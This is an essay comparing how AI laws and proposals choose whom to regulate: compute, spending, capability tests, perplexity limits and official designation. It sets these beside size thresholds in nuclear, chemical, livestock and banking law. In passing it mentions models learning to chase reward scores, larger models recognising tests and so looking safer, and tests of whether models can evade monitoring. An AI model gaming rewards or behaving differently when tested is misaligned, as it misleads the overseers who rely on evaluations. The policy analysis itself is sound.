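Gorse resembles a real company, Anthropic. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That probably explains why CSIS found no Claude model above the threshold in May. California's law still covers Anthropic if one of its models has crossed 10^26, but a developer that trained equally good models a little more efficiently could have no duties.

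*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes avoiding this problem by regulating large developers rather than particular models. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

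They argue, in part, that a "model" is becoming hard to define. A developer might use a covered model to discover a better design, then train a successor that needs too little compute to cross the threshold. A law based on compute has to specify whether the successor counts, what happens if a model keeps learning after release, and how large a change to an old model makes it a new one. A law that covers the company can instead require it to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, wherever they arise.

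They also point to dangers that come from the company rather than from any one model. A foreign government could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's monitoring systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons is combined with a weak model that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs, since a developer keeps changing its models and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. American law mostly approves drugs one product at a time, which makes sense because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

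One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the division would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. The affiliate rule in the state laws also treats related companies as one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say less about Elm. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for large developers won't cover them, and they admit they don't have a very good answer. They mention heavy spending on defences and restrictions on who may possess powerful models, though such restrictions would threaten personal liberty. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules in that case. That seems right, but another law would have to cover cheap, dangerous models.

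The claim that company thresholds need less updating is only partly convincing, because dollar figures also go out of date. A threshold of $1 billion a year in computing costs would not have covered Anthropic in 2023, but at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, the company would pass it in about nine days. The harm is limited as long as few other companies reach the threshold.

### Combining size with compute

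A revenue threshold alone would cover every large supermarket and oil company, so it needs a second test to identify AI developers. A compute threshold alone ignores what a developer can afford. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss laws that combine the two and consider them a sensible intermediate step. A law can require a developer to exceed both thresholds, which narrows its coverage, or either one, which widens it.

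The dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill shows why a test of company size is useful. The draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and David Sacks wrote in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern is reasonable if the threshold uses compute alone, because at the price trend described earlier many start-ups could afford a run of that size within five years. A test of revenue or research spending would exempt them regardless of price changes.

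Sacks also said the threshold was about 100 times lower than the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since leading models evidently don't all need that many.

Lawmakers can set a lower compute threshold if a size test protects small companies. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June, it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving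 Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

In the table, the combined test covers Gorse and exempts Fir. It also exempts Elm, and changing the numbers will not fix that, because a rule that exempts small companies also exempts those with dangerous models.

Ziosi's Carnegie report lists which companies to cover among the first choices California has to make in carrying out SB 53, and describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. If that is the law's purpose, missing Gorse is a worse mistake than including Fir, because the state would learn nothing from Gorse about one of the strongest models in existence, while Fir would only waste some money on paperwork.

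### Testing what the model can do

Executive Order 14409 relies on the classified test of cyber abilities described earlier. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.

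A test like this measures the danger itself rather than something that tends to accompany it. It would cover Elm's model despite its small budget and exclude Fir's despite its large one. But it measures only one danger, so it would miss a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. A broader law would need a separate test for each kind of harm, and some of those tests would be much harder to design than one for hacking.

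The questions should stay secret because developers could train their models to pass or fail a published test, and some of the tasks might help attackers. The case for also keeping the passing standard and the reasons for each decision secret seems weaker. Without them, outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) accused the administration of "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

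The order's framework is also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the government would collect sensitive details of models and cyber threats, and that attackers could target the government systems that store them.

A capability test also comes late, because it needs a model to test. Officials can examine saved copies during training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's abilities are hardest to determine at that stage and may not be settled until training ends. Later reinforcement learning can change them again. By the time Gorse's model fails a test, a thief could already have stolen its weights. Officials can therefore use a test to decide which precautions must come before release, but not who needs good security on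 the first day of training.

If legal duties begin only when a developer discovers a dangerous ability in its model, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on the developers' own research to learn what the models can do. The government could remove that incentive by making tests compulsory. But officials can't test every model, so the law would need another threshold, such as compute or company size, to establish which developers must submit models for testing.

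The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to maintain a current definition of frontier models, based on the capabilities relevant to the risks each law addresses. A civilian body that published its criteria would resolve much of the objection to secrecy, but not the objection about timing.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

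Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. For each token in a passage it hasn't seen, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of -ln(probability of the actual token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws.

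OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. The last two columns below convert them, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
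| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

The scores at which fluent conversation and new mathematics appeared differed by about ten percentage points. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and doesn't know what will appear near 0.7. This uncertainty is the argument for stopping to check, but it also makes any particular limit partly a guess.

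On November 30 OpenAI made this part of a wider proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity, used with other evaluations, would show when a model had reached a limit. To pass the first limit, developers would have to meet conditions on monitorability, which is how well people can follow and check what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of such a condition is a replacement for the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

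Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it improves when developers find better pre-training methods as well as when they use more chips. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a comment making this point by a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, earlier than most capability tests.

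The proposal is far from a usable threshold. Pachocki did not set a first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The limits would bind only companies that agreed to them, and a start-up like Elm might not agree.

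Pachocki lists other weaknesses. Developers use different test data, so their scores aren't comparable, and OpenAI's figures come from tests on its internal code, which outsiders don't have. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so regulators would need to set the limits closer together.

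### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), shows how much this omission matters. Its capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

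| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. A model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a high loss may also be capable. A perplexity limit would therefore probably miss Elm, whose model gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning.

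Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The article cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, if the limit used a test on computer code, a developer could leave some code out of pre-training to keep the model's score low, then teach it to program afterwards.

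This relates to Kaplan's third objection, that a limit on pre-training would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's recent tests, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pre-trained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. If that pattern is real, a limit that favoured small models with heavy reinforcement learning could make models less safe. Kaplan cautions that larger models also recognise tests more often, which may make them look safer than they are. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use a pause in pre-training to look for better training methods.

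Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan would combine capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The two companies agree that no single number is enough, but disagree about whether perplexity should be the main one.

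According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in measured capabilities has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

### Letting officials name a model

The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the AI Act defines the "high-impact capabilities" that justify designation by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. Designation is the only method in the table that could impose duties on Elm without Elm's cooperation.

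California considered a much weaker measure in a clause, later dropped from SB 53, that would have had the attorney general warn legislators about risks from smaller developers. A warning would have placed no duty on Elm, but it would have given the legislature a reason to act. The final law includes neither the warnings nor a power to designate, so covering a dangerous model from a small company would require a new statute.

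Officials can only designate models they know about. A start-up's model might attract attention if researchers noticed its test results, but Gorse's might not, because nobody outside the company has used it. The AI Act also mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU. A designation power therefore works best with a reporting duty that also covers internal models.

Official designation also gives officials room to favour one company over another. The EU limits this by publishing its criteria and giving providers the right to ask for reconsideration. The American order gives the director of the National Security Agency a similar choice without published criteria, although the framework imposes no duty on developers that choose not to take part.

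### Changing the threshold

In California, New York and Illinois, only the legislature can change the numerical thresholds, which can be badly out of date by the time they take effect. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the act's duties begin in January 2027, about 18 months later. Over that period, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold if it fell threefold a year, and more than 30-fold if it fell tenfold a year.

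California's annual review will help only a little, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions such as "large frontier developer", and legislators can ignore its recommendations. Gray and Noveroske, two lawyers who advise companies on SB 53, nonetheless warn that the review could lead to significant changes in the law's scope.

The European Commission can act faster. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows it to amend the thresholds to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the Act authorises it to make. The European Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

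Congress could give an American agency a similar power, but it would have to write the law carefully. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two relevant court doctrines. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, and under the "major questions doctrine" they expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. If a statute only told an agency to regulate "advanced AI", a company could challenge whatever number the agency chose. A statute that named the threshold and expressly let the agency change it would be harder to challenge.

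Letting an agency change thresholds quickly weakens democratic control. Legislators vote in public and answer to voters, while few people follow an agency's technical amendments. An agency that lowered a threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 operations could bring hundreds of models under the law without a vote. A legislature could keep some control by letting officials move the threshold only within a set range, such as 10^25 to 10^27, and requiring them to publish their reasons. It could also keep a veto like the one in the EU. Officials' discretion should also depend on what the threshold triggers. They can reasonably decide which developers must file a report, but the legislature should decide which developers need permission to train.

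## Size thresholds in nuclear, chemical, farming and banking law

Nuclear, chemical, farming and banking law all impose heavier rules above a certain size, and most of the thresholds are decades old. Legislators in these fields also had to choose between fixed numbers and official judgement. Their thresholds show where such numbers come from, how often governments change them and what companies do to stay below them.

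### Nuclear material and the critical mass

In the United States, a laboratory or company generally needs a licence to hold plutonium or enriched uranium. Many states have agreements with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that let them license small quantities, while the NRC keeps authority over larger ones. *Exemptions and Continued Regulatory Authority in Agreement States and in Offshore Waters*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets the dividing line at 350 grams of uranium-235, 200 grams of uranium-233 or 200 grams of plutonium.

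The regulation describes these as quantities "not sufficient to form a critical mass". A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes at least one more to split. If a site holds several materials, the operator divides each quantity by its own limit and adds the results. The site stays under state authority only if the sum is no more than 1. For a university with permission to hold 250 grams of uranium-235 and 100 grams of plutonium, the sum is

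250/350 + 100/200 = 1.21

so the NRC has authority, although neither material exceeds its own limit. The count covers everything the holder may have on the site at one time, even if the actual stock is smaller. The state AI laws do no such adding up across models.

The regulation gives no calculation for the limits. About 800 grams of uranium-235 or 500 grams of plutonium is the least that can sustain a chain reaction when dissolved in water under ideal conditions. The limits are a little under half of those minimums, so combining two full batches by mistake would probably still be safe. The gram limits date from 1962, and their section of the regulations has had one amendment, in 1965. The NRC has revised neighbouring sections many times since, most recently in March 2026.

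Some activities need a federal licence whatever the quantity, including running a reactor, importing or exporting nuclear material and dumping it at sea. Federal rules on physical protection have a much lower threshold and apply to anyone holding more than 15 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium-235, presumably because a thief could combine small amounts from several sites.

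Nuclear law lets states regulate small quantities of material and reserves large quantities for the federal government. AI law in 2026 is almost the opposite, since three states regulate the largest models and the federal government has no binding size threshold for training them.

### Chlorine in the United States

In 1990, Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set thresholds for hazardous chemicals, six years after a leak of methyl isocyanate from a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The agency's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) explains in unusual detail how the EPA chose them.

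The agency scored each toxic chemical on how poisonous it is and how easily it becomes airborne, and gave chemicals with similar scores the same threshold. It set the lowest threshold at 500 pounds, about the contents of a drum. It proposed a maximum of 10,000 pounds, but raised this to 20,000, a typical amount for a site to handle, after companies complained that 15 of the proposed thresholds were stricter than those protecting workers inside the plants. It chose 5,000 pounds for explosives because detonating that much could produce a dangerous blast wave 100 metres away.

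The agency ranked the chemicals scientifically but set the ends of the scale partly by the size of ordinary containers. It rejected a more scientific method, which would have modelled how much vapour it takes to reach a dangerous concentration 100 metres from a leak. It also declined to adjust the thresholds for the population around each site or the quality of the site's safety equipment, because no such method would work uniformly across the country. Companies address those local factors in their safety plans instead. This resembles the argument for using training compute as a first filter and leaving the details to later tests.

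EPA's *List of Regulated Substances under the Risk Management Program* sets the threshold for chlorine at 2,500 pounds, or about 1.1 tonnes. The threshold applies to the largest quantity in one process at any one time, counting separate tanks together if a single accident could involve them. The agency rejected annual use as a measure because a plant can't release a year's supply in one accident.

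A site above the threshold must assess its hazards, run a prevention programme, prepare for emergencies and submit a risk management plan to the government, but it does not need the agency's approval to operate. Even below the threshold, anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance has a general duty to identify the dangers, run a safe facility and limit the harm if something leaks.

The state AI laws impose no comparable duty on developers whose training runs use fewer than 10^26 operations. A general duty of care would cover Elm, the invented start-up with a cheap model that is very good at hacking, without making every small company write a safety framework. But the duty would be vague, and regulators would often learn of a breach only after an accident.

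The law requires the EPA to review its list at least every five years, and anyone can petition to add or remove a substance. Accident records influence these decisions. The agency had planned to list sulphuric acid, but companies showed that some of the reported accidents had involved oleum, a more volatile mixture, so the agency listed oleum instead. The list no longer includes explosives, and the minimum concentration at which it covers hydrochloric acid has risen from 30% in 1994 to 37%.

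Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to work out what a threshold is for before choosing it. When the EPA was setting new chemical thresholds, some companies asked it to reuse the quantities it already had for local emergency planning. It refused because the new thresholds would trigger compulsory work at each site, while the old ones only identified hazards for towns to consider. California was less careful when it took 10^26 operations from a federal reporting order and attached different duties to it.

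### Chlorine in Europe

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town where a plant released dioxin in 1976. It sets two thresholds for most substances, and both count the total amount on a site, not the amount in each process. For chlorine, the thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes.

A site with at least 10 tonnes must notify the authorities before construction or operation, naming its substances and quantities, and must adopt a written policy for preventing major accidents. Inspectors normally visit at least every three years. At 25 tonnes the operator must also write a safety report, review it every five years and prepare an emergency plan. Visits become yearly, and people living nearby must receive safety information without having to ask for it.

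The upper tier comes close to licensing because the authority must give its conclusions on the safety report before a new site opens, and can prohibit the site from operating. It must prohibit operation if the precautions are seriously deficient, though the operator can appeal. No AI law in force requires a government to reach a conclusion about a model before its training starts.

European chlorine thresholds have fallen over time. The first directive (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1982) set separate thresholds for plants that process chlorine and sites that only store it. *Council Directive 87/216/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) lowered them so that the heavier duties would reach more sites handling particularly toxic substances. A 1996 directive replaced them with the present pair.

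| Directive | Threshold for processing | Storage, lighter duties | Storage, heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 50 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| 1987 | 25 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 75 tonnes |
| 1996 and 2012 | Same as for storage | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |

The 1987 directive also cut the threshold for methyl isocyanate, the Bhopal chemical, from one tonne to 150 kilograms. Officials could not respond to an AI accident this way under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which would only let them raise thresholds.

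American and European regulators set different thresholds even when they measure a physical hazard. The table converts the American thresholds into tonnes and compares them with the European Union's list.

| Substance | United States | EU lower tier | EU upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1.1 | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Ammonia (anhydrous) | 4.5 | 50 | 200 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

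The American threshold for chlorine is about one-ninth of the European one, while the American threshold for methyl isocyanate is 30 times higher. The American rules count the amount in one process and the European rules count the amount on a whole site, but that can't explain why the American threshold is lower for one chemical and higher for the other. The tenfold gap between the EU's and California's compute thresholds looks less strange beside these figures. Even regulators who know exactly how a poison works have to decide how much risk to accept and how many sites they can supervise.

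### Livestock and water permits

American environmental law mostly leaves farming alone. Large feedlots are an exception because their waste can kill fish on a massive scale and contaminate drinking water, as the Congressional Research Service's *Animal Waste and Water Quality* explains. The rules apply to farms that confine and feed animals for at least 45 days a year on ground without growing vegetation. eCFR's *Concentrated animal feeding operations* lists the number of animals that makes such a farm "large":

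| Animal | Number |
|---|---|
| Mature dairy cows | 700 |
| Other cattle, apart from veal calves | 1,000 |
| Pigs of 55 pounds or more | 2,500 |
| Horses | 500 |
| Sheep or lambs | 10,000 |
| Turkeys | 55,000 |
| Laying hens, dry manure | 82,000 |
| Laying hens, liquid manure | 30,000 |

Under these thresholds, one dairy cow counts as about 1.4 other cattle and one pig as 0.4, which roughly reflects how much waste each animal produces. A law article excerpted in vLex's *Concentrated animal feeding operations* calls the EPA's source a "poop equivalency table". The ratios do not explain why the base is 1,000 cattle. The most likely reason seems to be that it is a round number.

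For hens, the threshold also depends on the manure system, since liquid manure can spill or overflow into a stream. President Biden's AI order similarly set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data.

A large livestock operation may not discharge waste into public waters without a permit. The farmer applies for an individual permit or files a notice to join a general one, together with a plan for managing manure. Officials review the plan, invite public comment and can require changes before they grant coverage. The permit licenses only the discharge, so a farm with 5,000 cattle that releases nothing into public waters doesn't need one.

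A medium-sized dairy farm, with 200 to 699 cows, falls under the rules if its waste reaches public waters through a ditch or pipe, or if a stream runs through the area where the animals live. Officials can also designate a farm of any size that contributes significantly to pollution, but they must inspect it first. If the farm is smaller than medium-sized, they must also find that it discharges in one of those two ways. The European Commission can similarly designate an AI model below 10^25 operations, but it has no equivalent of an on-site inspection.

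Two neighbouring farms with the same owner count as one, so an owner can't avoid the threshold by splitting a herd between them. Each species is counted separately, however, whereas different nuclear materials are added together. A farm with 690 dairy cows and 2,400 pigs does not count as large, although it is just below the threshold for each.

The main animal counts have hardly changed. The *Compliance and Enforcement Quick Finder* contains an earlier version of the rules with the same figures for cattle, dairy cows, pigs, horses, sheep and turkeys. The EPA cited 25 years of change in the industry when it proposed an overhaul, but the final rule of 2003 mainly altered the poultry figures. The permit requirement changed more. The 2003 rule required every large operation to apply for a permit, but federal appeals courts ruled in 2005 and 2011 that the agency could demand one only from farms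 that actually discharge.

### Banks and the $250 billion line

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Congress decided that the largest banks needed stricter supervision because the failure of one could bring down others. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied this supervision automatically to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The extra rules include holding more capital to absorb losses, passing stress tests that simulate a severe recession, and planning for an orderly failure. Every bank already needs a licence, so exceeding the threshold only adds supervision.

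The statute's stated purpose, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *12 U.S.C. § 5365*, is to reduce risks from "large, interconnected financial institutions". It contains no formula for deriving the $50 billion threshold from this purpose. A bank's assets are a rough measure of how much damage its failure could do, but they don't show how risky its loans are or how many other banks depend on it.

In May 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. The change had support from both parties, passing the House by 258 votes to 159 and the Senate by 67 to 31, according to NYU's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*. The full increase took effect 18 months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* describes the resulting tiers:

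| Bank's assets | Stricter supervision after 2018 | US banks when the tiers were new |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | No, apart from a duty to have a risk committee | 5 |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | If the Federal Reserve decides it is needed | 11 |
| $250 billion or more | Automatic | Not given |

Officials can also consider factors other than size. Under a note to the statute on govinfo, the government's publishing site, any bank on the list of globally important banks is treated as having $250 billion in assets, whatever its actual total. A council of regulators can also designate financial companies that aren't banks. The 2018 bill did not change that power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks*.

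Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, well above the old threshold but below the new, higher one. Signature Bank and First Republic, which also failed that spring, were between the two thresholds as well. The Federal Reserve's own *Review of the Federal Reserve’s Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) attributed the failure mainly to the bank's managers, but found that weaker standards after 2018 and less assertive supervision had contributed. The old rules might not have saved the bank, since supervisors had noticed some of its problems and acted slowly. Still, the Federal Reserve had the power to apply stricter rules to banks of this size and had largely chosen not to. If a legislature gives officials similar discretion below an AI threshold, they may not use it either.

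### What firms do near a threshold

If a duty begins at a certain size, some firms will stay just below it. Economists call the resulting excess of firms below the threshold "bunching". To measure it, they estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes further from the threshold, and compare that estimate with the actual number.

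The best-known example comes from France, where many labour laws begin at 50 employees. A firm of that size must, for example, set up a works council and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop at 50.

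They then used the size of the distortion to estimate what the laws cost. Firms behaved as if hiring the 50th worker brought a permanent 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 50 workers who each cost €40,000 a year, that would be €46,000 a year. The cost to the economy was much larger than the cost of the paperwork, because productive firms stayed small and hired fewer people. The estimated loss was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to keep everyone employed.

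*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) found that American banks bunched below the Dodd-Frank size thresholds. The amount of bunching implied substantial compliance costs, though well below what the banks themselves reported. That gap is a reason for caution in AI policy, where most estimates of compliance costs come from companies or their critics. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found signs that livestock farms also adjusted their size to stay below the animal counts that trigger federal regulation.

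Some bunching reflects misreporting rather than a real change in size. A firm with 52 workers can report 49, and the statistics will show the same excess as if it had stopped hiring. This matters more for AI than for farming because inspectors can count cows themselves, while AI developers mostly measure their own training runs.

Bunching below a threshold can sometimes serve the rule's purpose. If an American waterworks with two connected 2,000-pound chlorine containers removes one to get below the 2,500-pound threshold, it halves the worst possible leak, which is what the regulators wanted. By contrast, a French firm that refuses to hire a 50th worker makes nobody safer. An AI developer that stops training at 9.9 x 10^25 operations is much more like the French firm, because its model is almost as capable as one trained slightly longer.

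### No evidence yet of bunching by AI developers

No published study has shown that AI developers keep training runs below a legal threshold. Such behavior would be very hard to detect in the public data because CSIS's list has fewer than 20 models above 10^25 operations, compared with many thousands of firms in the French study.

The estimates are also too rough to show an excess of models just below the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model trained with 9.5 x 10^25 operations could appear anywhere between 4.3 x 10^25 and 2.1 x 10^26.

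Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 operations. This is more likely the result of efficient training than of deliberate bunching below the threshold, since the company has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its models. Also, once one model has brought a large developer under the law, the developer would avoid little more than a transparency report by keeping its next model below the threshold.

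A developer planning a run slightly above the line could avoid it cheaply. On the trend that Ho and colleagues found in Meta's Llama models, reducing a run from 1.1 x 10^26 operations to 10^26 would lower the capability score by

0.168 x ln(1.1) = 0.016 points

while reducing one from 3 x 10^26 would cost 0.18 points. For comparison, GPT-4.5 scored about half a point more than GPT-4. Any bunching would therefore probably come from developers with plans just over the threshold, and leading companies with much larger runs would have little reason to join them.

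The incentive depends heavily on the duty. On the figures used earlier, complying with a disclosure law might cost less than 1% of the price of a run at the threshold. Suppose a licensing law instead made the developer wait 90 days while its 25,000 chips stood idle. At $2 per chip-hour, the delay would cost

25,000 x 24 x 90 x $2 = $108 million

or more than three-quarters of the $139 million price of the run. A company would try to use the chips for something else in the meantime, so the real cost would be lower. Even so, legislators who replace a reporting duty with a licence should expect far more runs to end just below the line.

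The EU is in the best position to check whether models cluster just below its threshold, because its law requires developers to document training compute even for models below 10^25, and the Commission could request these figures. The American states collect nothing from developers below 10^26, so they would see only the models above that threshold.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Measure | Cause of harm or proxy? | What crossing triggers | Can officials reach below the line? | Changes to the number |
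|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Grams held | Cause | A federal licence instead of a state one | For certain activities, such as some waste disposal | Section amended once, in 1965 |
| US chemicals | Pounds in one process | Cause | Safety programme and a report | No designation of single sites, but a general duty applies to all | List reviewed at least every five years |
| EU chemicals | Tonnes on site | Cause | Notification, then a safety report that officials must review | No, for a single site | Chlorine lowered in 1987 and 1996 |
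| Livestock | Animals confined | Close proxy for waste | A licence, if the farm discharges | Yes, after an inspection | Poultry changed in 2003; most others unchanged |
| Banks | Assets | Proxy | Stricter supervision | Yes, from $100 billion, and for globally important banks of any size | Raised once, in 2018 |
| State AI laws | Training compute, then revenue | Proxy | Disclosure and reporting; registration in two states from 2027 | No | None |
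| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute | Proxy | Notification and risk management | Yes | None |

Most of the regimes that rely on proxies for harm let officials regulate operations below the size threshold. Livestock inspectors can bring a small farm under the rules if it pollutes a river, and the Federal Reserve can supervise a bank with $150 billion in assets more strictly. The state AI laws use a weaker proxy than the livestock rules and give officials no such power. Of the features lawmakers could borrow from the older regimes, this power has the most support in the table.

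Political pressure and accidents, as well as the pace of industry change, affect how often a threshold changes. The livestock counts stayed the same through decades of upheaval in farming, while Congress raised the bank threshold after eight years. Banks had a strong interest in a higher threshold, and a majority in Congress agreed with them. The Bhopal disaster created pressure for stricter rules, and new chemical regulations followed in the United States and Europe. A fixed number in an AI statute may likewise stay unchanged until an accident or a lobbying campaign leads legislators to revise it.

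### Where the analogies fail

The most important difference is that a gram of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1965, whereas an operation of training compute buys more capability each year. Suppose the amount of plutonium needed for a chain reaction fell threefold a year, one of the lower estimates for the compute needed to reach a given capability. After five years, regulators would have had to cut the limit from 200 grams to

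200 / 3^5 = 0.8 grams

to keep the same margin of safety. A number that nobody has changed for 60 years is a sign of success in nuclear law, but the same neglect would make a compute threshold almost meaningless.

AI also has no known equivalent of a critical mass. A chain reaction can sustain itself only above a certain quantity of plutonium, so the threshold corresponds to a real change in behaviour. Models sometimes gain an ability abruptly, but regulators can't know in advance at what compute total this will happen. Chlorine is a better comparison, because a leak of 2,600 pounds is only slightly worse than one of 2,400. But the EPA could rank chlorine against other poisons using laboratory data and a long record of accidents. AI regulators have very few accidents to learn from, and some of the kinds they are trying to prevent have never happened.

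The older measures also depend on what is present now, whereas training compute measures the computation already used to make a model. A farmer who sells half a herd can leave the large category, and a factory that uses up its chlorine no longer has any that could leak. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations stays above that threshold permanently, even once far more capable models are common. Its developer can copy it onto thousands of machines without adding to the total. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, even though the chips that an inspector might have counted are still in the data centre.

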